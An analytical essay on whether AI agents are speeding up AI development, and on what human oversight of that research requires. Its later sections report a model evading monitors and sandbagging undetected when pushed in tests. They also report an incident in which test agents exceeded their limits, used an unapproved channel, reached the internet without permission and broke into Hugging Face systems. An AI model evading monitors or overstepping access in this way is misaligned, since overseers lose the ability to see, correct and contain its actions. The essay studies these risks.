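The nine-hour figure for OpenAI is therefore a projection. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is four hours, only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than Mythos Preview, so the true ratio may well be higher than 15. But if the rule overestimates their ability by the equivalent of five ECI points, the ratio falls from 33 to about 17.

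A more serious problem is that the two measures may use the working time of different people. Unlike METR's testers, OpenAI's researchers know the code, so if OpenAI's estimates refer to them, the same task will look much shorter in its data. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, and replies that the gap is larger. But the two effects multiply, so a tenfold difference in speed would leave only a factor of about three unexplained at OpenAI and four at Google.

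METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make small repairs to METR's own software. Dividing OpenAI's gap of 33 by those ratios would leave a gap of about two to seven. The comparison is reasonable because the repairs are fairly similar to the short tasks at the 80% level. However, OpenAI's September post describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time a newcomer would take, no correction is needed and the gap is still 33.

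METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts lengthened them by 28 to 47%, which would widen Naam's gap. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

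Part of the gap is real, whether tasks are timed by how long they take a newcomer or an expert. Requests from colleagues can be vague, tools break, and people may want something other than what they literally asked for. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. But Naam's 33-fold gap probably overstates how much harder real work is, because it also includes the difference between a newcomer's time and an expert's.

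His second claim, that real horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, is harder to dismiss. If experts are always ten times as fast as newcomers, the difference affects the length of every horizon but not its growth. The growth does depend on the chosen success rate. On the curves calculated above from OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, whereas METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.9-fold growth. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, from 13 minutes to 16.

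Agents at OpenAI thus seem to have become much better at long tasks they used to fail, while remaining unreliable on short ones. This improvement is very useful to a researcher who can check the result and try again, but it makes little difference to one who wants to hand over work without checking it. The estimates come from two success rates per month, so the contrast between the two horizons could shrink with better data or a different mix of tasks.

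How long the gap will matter also depends on the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's projected benchmark horizon in about a year and a half. At the rate calculated for OpenAI's 80% horizon, they would take about eight years.

### Which steps people still do better

Agents have made the most progress in the middle of the research loop, in work such as finding out why an experiment crashed. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask these questions. This evidence is useful because it comes from researchers' choices between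 human and AI help, not from an AI classifier.

They also say they value agents highly for such work. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they had to choose which colleagues would leave.

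AI systems still do some engineering tasks much better than others. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 72% of tasks that involved answering technical questions but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Such an environment includes the tasks a model will practise on and the rule for rewarding it. A mistake there can teach the next model the wrong behaviour, so human engineers still matter a great deal at this step.

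OpenAI's figures have no human baseline, however, so they do not show how far ahead of agents people are. An engineer given the same requests would also fail at some, because a few are impossible or badly described. The 29% does show that agents often need a person's help with these tasks.

Between August and October, according to TechRadar, agents succeeded in 58% of analysis tasks and 69% of communication tasks, compared with 43% of research infrastructure tasks. Agents could do better at analysis than at infrastructure even if they lack judgement, because "analysis" can mean plotting the results of an experiment as well as deciding whether they justify a large training run, and researchers probably hand over mostly the simpler tasks. In the Kirgis study, where agents had to carry an analysis through to a conclusion, the experts rejected the result.

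The evidence for a human advantage is most consistent for choosing what to study and judging the quality of work, though much of it is self-assessment. OpenAI's researchers believe they are still better at picking promising directions and assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. People may overrate their own judgement, and one researcher was not at all confident that the advantage would last. METR's test of evaluation design offers more independent support for a human advantage, since METR doesn't sell models and its staff scored actual designs.

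How well agents choose research directions is also hard to observe. Agents at OpenAI do very little high-level planning, which could mean that they are bad at it or that researchers seldom ask them to. To find out, a company could have agents and researchers rank the same 50 proposed experiments, then run all 50 and compare the rankings with the results. This would be expensive, but it would replace opinions about research taste with a score, at least for experiments that give a clear answer within weeks.

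The human lead in research seems to have narrowed most recently in original ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited only people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but gave Codex some of the credit for GPT-6.2 Astra. One attributed key insights to Codex, Infobae reports. Another said that the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, and when an idea develops in conversation, nobody can say exactly how much each side contributed. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

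## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Agents now do much of the work between a research idea and its result. The fourth premise of the argument is that this speeds up AI progress as a whole. It might not, because research includes work that agents have not made faster, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### Why faster work need not mean faster progress

Amdahl's law gives the speed of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole runs

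1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. The term 1 − p is the time the unaffected work still takes, and p/s is what remains of the rest. Suppose AI makes 55% of a laboratory's work twelve times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 45 days for the unaffected part and 4.6 days for the rest, or just under 50 in all. The laboratory is about twice as fast, although it does more than half of its work at twelve times the old speed.

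Making the same agents faster would add little. At 24 times the old speed, the project would take 47 days, and with infinitely fast agents it would still take 45. If agents instead took on more kinds of work, so that the twelvefold speed applied to 80% of the project, it would take 27 days. This laboratory would therefore gain more speed from agents that can do what people still do, such as choosing experiments, than from agents that program faster.

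The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people do more of whatever becomes easier. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

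Eight times as much code could mean only twice as much research. When code is easy to produce, people probably also write programs they would once have skipped, so results don't rise in proportion to code. In one common economic model, if coding accounts for a third of the value of the work and the rest stays the same, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code doubles output. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by 59%.

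Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). This gap is a good reason not to measure progress by the amount of code. Releases are also a poor measure of research, since a laboratory can learn a lot from experimental code that it never ships.

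### When gains build on one another

Daniel Kokotajlo expects recursive self-improvement, a runaway process in which AI builds its own successors with little or no human work. No company has reported such a process. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, a weaker form of the process can occur with people still involved, if better models help researchers build the next ones sooner.

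Progress in this loop accelerates only if each gain in ability increases research speed by a larger factor than it increases the difficulty of the next gain. Suppose the first gain takes 12 months and every gain makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each further gain takes 1.25 times as much work as the one before, progress accelerates: the second gain takes 12 × 1.25/1.5 = 10 months, the third 8.3 and the fourth 6.9. If each further gain takes 1.8 times as much work, progress slows down even though AI helps researchers just as much, with the second gain taking 14.4 months, the third 17.3 and the fourth 20.7.

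The accelerating series cannot continue forever, since it would fit infinitely many gains into six years. Amdahl's law shows one way it could end. If AI can do only 55% of the work, research can never run more than 2.2 times as fast as it did without AI, and two 1.5-fold gains would reach that limit. After that, each gain would take longer than the last, unless AI also learned to do more kinds of work.

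*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Whitfill and Cunningham of METR, discusses an economic model of whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. To tell whether it is that strong at a real company, one would need to know how much each new AI model speeds up research and how quickly improvements become harder to find. Benchmark scores reflect only the combined effect of the two. A company could make steady progress because AI helps little and the problems are no harder than before, or because AI helps a great deal and the problems have become much harder.

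### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined unreleased models' scores, computing power used for training, headcount, code output and staff surveys. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

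METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team reached these estimates by judgement after seeing all the evidence, including some it could not publish.

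The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval accounts for chance variation in the scores, but not for the analyst's choice of models, benchmarks and statistical method. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this range. The extremes seem to be unusual, because almost every version of the analysis gave a figure of around two, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk.

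Part of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

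### Whether the faster trend will last

Public models' scores alone could also be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with growth at the old rate otherwise, but thezvi points out that the later unreleased models do not fit this pattern. The jump was large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted it into METR's time horizons and got about 2.9 doublings in two months, from 12 hours to 87. METR's own estimate for the model was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with 87 hours but does not confirm it.

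A one-off jump may still explain part of the increase. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings such a jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4. In the example with 19 points a year, roughly 14 would then reflect the new rate, and the other five would come from the jump.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. This does not fully answer Ord's argument, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps. In a different reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. According to 80,000 Hours, METR says the redacted evidence made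 it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can give some weight to METR's judgement, but they cannot compare the redacted evidence with Ord's explanation. Results from more models will help settle the matter, since the rate should fall back towards 1.4 if Ord is right.

Another doubt is whether the acceleration looks large partly because Anthropic started from a slower rate than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. If its models had been gaining 10 points a year while its rivals' gained 14, a rise to 19 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only 1.4 times the rivals'. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make its progress look smaller in comparison than it is. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist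 Karthik Tadepalli checked this part of the analysis with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

OpenAI's staff also rely heavily on agents, but the company found only a small increase on a similar measure, which is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI on research. Anthropic may have better agents or use them better, but it may also have had more room to catch up. Until a second company shows a comparable rise, the figure of 1.9 is weak evidence about how AI assistance affects research in general.

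The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, and its points may not represent equal amounts of ability. These problems could make the acceleration look too large or too small. According to 80,000 Hours, METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not risen much faster than before, even as AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which can hide further improvement.

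### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. That is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old rate, AI adds 0.8 of the old rate and other causes add 0.2. If it actually moves at 1.4 times its old rate, AI adds about 0.3.

The published argument for the 80% is largely a process of elimination. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. According to 80,000 Hours, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. That leaves AI assistance, which has grown throughout the period. The argument depends on having considered every plausible alternative, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence readers would need to check this.

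80,000 Hours also points to the timing, because the acceleration seems to begin around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The timing is therefore weaker support for the 80% than it seems. A better test would be whether progress sped up again each time Anthropic's researchers got a much better model.

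Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People invented this training method when AI agents could still do little research. Reasoning models were already common by October 2025, so their arrival does not fully explain what happened at Anthropic, but a later human discovery could have had a similar effect.

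Anthropic's own staff report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not company-wide gains.

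Twelvefold productivity and a twofold acceleration are compatible if, as in the example above, the gain applies to 55% of the work. But nobody has measured that share. At 30%, the company would be 1.4 times as fast, and at 80%, almost four times as fast. The polls therefore cannot settle the disagreement between METR and Ord, even if every answer is accurate.

Employees probably overestimate how much AI increases their productivity. In a survey for the technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, 16 Anthropic employees estimated on average that the model made them 2.5 times as productive. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview that coding models sped up the company's work as a whole by perhaps 15 to 20%. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from early 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times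 as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This estimate covers only engineering, so the effect on overall progress was probably smaller.

The answers also depend on how people understand the question. Someone who says "12 times" may mean that a task now takes five minutes instead of an hour, or that they finish 12 times as many tasks, including some that weren't worth doing before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question from an earlier survey and say how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and added that its own earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The rise from six to 12 may still be informative if the same people answered the same question both times, since a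 constant tendency to exaggerate would affect both figures equally.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much models improve from better methods rather than more compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also has no figures for acceleration at individual stages of training.

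Data on algorithmic progress would be especially useful. If Anthropic's researchers were finding better methods twice as fast as before, that would be much more direct evidence of faster research than a rise in test scores, which can also come from a bigger model. Data for each stage of training would also help identify the cause of a speedup. If AI is the main cause, progress should have sped up most in the stages where researchers use it most.

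Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive. If the report described which uses of AI speed up research most, rivals could copy them, and the risks METR was investigating would grow.

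Anthropic could still show the evidence to a second group of evaluators under the same secrecy, and they could report whether they reached the same conclusion. Anthropic currently decides who sees the data, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

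McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. Five days later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

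### Forecasts of self-sustaining AI research

METR's report changed some forecasters' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

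The report also seemed to put events ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI research doesn't reach a comparable speed until early 2027. 80,000 Hours suggests that reality may be a few months ahead of schedule. That supports the scenario's account of the early stages, but not of the later ones, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. METR found that AI was still mostly an assistant to human researchers.

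The most alarming forecasts assume that the speed-up keeps growing. 80,000 Hours describes how the time needed for two years of earlier progress could shrink from twelve months to six, then three, then six weeks. The published scores do not show that this has begun. METR's calculation compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it cannot distinguish a growing speed-up from a single increase. METR says the speed-up could be increasing, but outsiders would need the redacted data to judge how likely this is.

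The technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated the change in speed since late 2025 at 1.5 or more, the report on Haiku 5.5 estimated it at 1.7, and METR estimated it at 1.9. These figures do not show the increase from one month to the next, because each estimates the change since late 2025. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes more models.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated a different trend, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude's share rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. If it keeps rising linearly, it will reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve,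 which rises fastest in the middle, the same two figures give 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Neither calculation shows whether the last tasks to be automated are much harder than the first.

If those last tasks include choosing research directions, Amdahl's law would keep the effect on progress modest until AI could do them well. A bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power could also weaken the feedback, even if agents kept improving. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in any of these for the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and says it is not confident in its current one.

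Companies can also choose not to use every gain immediately. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. He announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the delay. If Anthropic really is progressing twice as fast as it did before October 2025, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a delay of about three months would have then.

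## What human oversight of AI research requires, and what weakens it

The argument's fifth premise is that human oversight weakens as research becomes faster and harder to follow. A person can oversee research by AI agents only if they have information about what the agents did, the competence to judge it, the time to do so, and the authority to stop or reverse the work. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another.

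Suppose a research lead must approve a large training run that agents have prepared. She has the expertise, the time and the power to refuse, but she sees only a summary in which an agent left out a failed test. Although she is formally in charge, she would approve the run however serious the failure was. Her approval would be no better a safeguard if she had the complete record but only ten minutes to read it, or if she found the failure after her superiors had promised the model to customers.

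Published figures on automation mostly show who holds the formal role. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that when Claude "leads" a piece of work at Anthropic, a person still supervises, corrects and approves it, but the definition of "leads" doesn't require that person to understand the result. The paper also finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measure of how well staff understand what their agents produce.

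### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

People can oversee agents by approving each step, by supervising with the power to intervene, or by reviewing the work afterwards.

Having a person approve each step gives the most control in theory, but there are too many agents for this to be practical. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If each took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to approve an action, the company would need 5,000 people who did nothing else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are optimistic about human control of AI, also reject this method for most purposes. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the approver usually ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or that a less safe competitor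 without the delay wins.

A supervisor lets the agents work and steps in when something goes wrong. This takes much less time, but it depends on someone or something noticing the problem in time to act. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages in a company's adoption of AI and placed Anthropic at the third. According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at this stage manage by exception, looking only at cases that automatic checks flag. At the fourth stage, which Cherny said Anthropic was pushing towards, Claude also starts most of the agents.

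Reviewing work afterwards takes even less effort, because people can choose a sample and read it at their own pace. It works only if the records are good and the damage is reversible. A programmer can undo a faulty code change in minutes, but nobody can take back private data once it is public. Bodkin and colleagues warn that if a flaw in research code passes into a trained model, fixing it may require retraining, and people may never detect it.

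### When agents write faster than people can read

The best data on reviewers' time come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. By April 2026, output per developer was 2.09 times its early 2025 level among the 564 developers with enough data.

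| Measure | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
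| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests without human review rose more than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. With 310 pull requests and a review rate of 68%, about 99 have none, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests, up from 39, but the number without a written human comment rose from 61 to 245.

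The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change both fell only slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because a large amount of obviously broken code would have forced developers to undo more of it.

Steady merge and revert rates don't show that the code is as sound as before. Developers revert a change only when someone notices a problem. Suppose that out of every 1,000 changes, developers revert 20 that visibly break something and miss five that contain a security flaw. If weaker review raises the number of missed flaws to 50, the revert rate is still 2%. The merge rate is even less informative, because reviewers who approve changes without reading them will keep it high. In AI research, a fault may stay hidden longer than in ordinary software,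 for example if a mistake in a training environment affects only how the next model behaves.

The company may also be unusual, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues therefore treat the rise in output as closer to an upper bound than an average. An AI developer has similar advantages, though, so its reviewers may face at least as much pressure.

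When people read only a small part of the work, they can miss most of its faults. If reviewers read 5% of changes and spot 80% of the faults in them, they catch 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, of all faults, assuming faults are equally common in the changes they don't read. Perfect reviewers would catch only 5%. Choosing riskier changes to read would help far more. If the 5% they read contained half of all faults, the same reviewers would catch 40%. But a person, or an AI system with its own blind spots, would first have to identify the riskiest changes.

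Evidence from open-source software, where anyone can propose changes, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from humans, although projects merged all five agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones.

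Bodkin and colleagues found that comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. This can happen even if comments per pull request rise. If a pull request is three times as long and draws twice as many comments, it gets a third fewer comments per line. The He study found a similar combination at one company, where AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers seem to take AI-written code seriously when they look at it, but they look at a shrinking share of it.

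### What people can see of a model's reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in text called a chain of thought, which can show why an agent took a step and what it intends to do next. People can't read the reasoning of thousands of agents, so developers use another model to read it and flag anything that looks wrong.

The chain of thought has become a less reliable source of information. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's technical documentation, quoted in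 The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

These findings come mostly from tests in which people told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show its ability to do so rather than its tendency to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and found that it breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

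The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If the newer model gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI's other tests point to better behaviour, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the flag counts alone are not enough to confirm it.

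Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes some specialists' alarm that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its calculations through the same layers several times. Such a network can do more of its computation before it writes any text. The specialists mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it in later models until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. It would achieve little for one company to keep its models' reasoning readable if its rivals gained speed by not doing so.

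Researchers also see less of the finished work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, said that staff had little choice but to have a second instance of Astra read what the first had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, but they describe a shift that review statistics can miss, because a person who approves a code change after reading an AI's summary of it still counts as a human reviewer.

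### Whether people can still judge the work

A person who receives accurate information about AI research still has to recognise mistakes in the research. People acquire that skill largely by doing research themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the operators' abilities decline.

In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not save them much time on average. Reviewers of AI-written code need to be able to read and debug it. Because the experiments studied people learning something new, they do not show that experienced researchers lose existing skills. But a laboratory could fail to train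 new experts even if its current ones stay competent for years.

Even a competent reviewer may stop checking because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. In experiments from 1996, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less of this bias. Clear responsibility may therefore improve oversight, but only if reviewers have time to check. An engineer accountable for 200 approvals a day can't investigate each one.

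At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Automation bias, a shortage of time, or better code that gave reviewers less to criticise would each produce this pattern. The company could test for automation bias by planting known faults in some changes and showing half the reviewers a favourable AI review. If those reviewers caught fewer of the faults than the others, automation bias would be the likely cause.

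To test understanding directly, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that research. Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI developer whose published rules contain such a requirement.

A few random audits would be enough to show that a company's staff were losing track of the work in general, but they would probably miss a single badly understood change. If nobody understands a fraction f of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one such part is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits when f is 25% and 90 audits when f is 5%.

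### The cost of stopping

Formal authority to stop AI research can be hard to use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warns that AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Companies have an interest in describing this pressure as irresistible, because that excuses them from resisting it. But the statement also shows that people who have the authority to stop the work do not feel free to use it.

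The same pressure can affect an engineer on night duty. Suppose one alert in 100 signals a serious breach that would cost $50 million, and stopping the work costs $100,000. Ignoring an alert has an expected cost of $500,000, so the engineer should stop the work every time. But 99 of 100 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If a company judges its engineers by how much computing time they waste, they will learn to let the work continue.

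Outside evaluators have less authority than the company's own staff. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic gives six METR employees similar access to its premises and researchers to what its own staff have, but that such access remains at the companies' discretion. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An evaluator in this position may have excellent information and be competent to judge it, but still have to persuade the company to stop.

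### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, oversight failed at OpenAI even though people had the authority to act. AI agents taking cybersecurity tests went beyond their limits and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had signs of trouble almost eight weeks before it began to stop the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unapproved channel and that agents had reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team closed some gaps and the tests resumed. Within a week,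 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, after another alert.

Oversight failed mainly because people lacked information. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but those monitors did not run on these tests. The leaders who handled the outage in July also did not know what one team had seen in May, so they did not understand its significance. The decision on 27 June showed poor judgement, though the staff on call may have known too little to judge well. There was enough time, since more than three weeks passed between the alert and the decision to stop.

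OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But during its investigation the company also improved its monitoring methods to recognise this particular kind of behaviour, and they may do worse on something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, so in the most severe cases OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

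The incident supports the fifth premise only in part. Incomplete monitoring and poor communication between teams are familiar causes of accidents, and they could have caused trouble with much weaker systems. But the agents' abilities mattered too. OpenAI had tested the barriers meant to contain them, and the agents got through by finding security flaws that nobody knew about. As AI systems improve, the same organisational mistake can do more damage.

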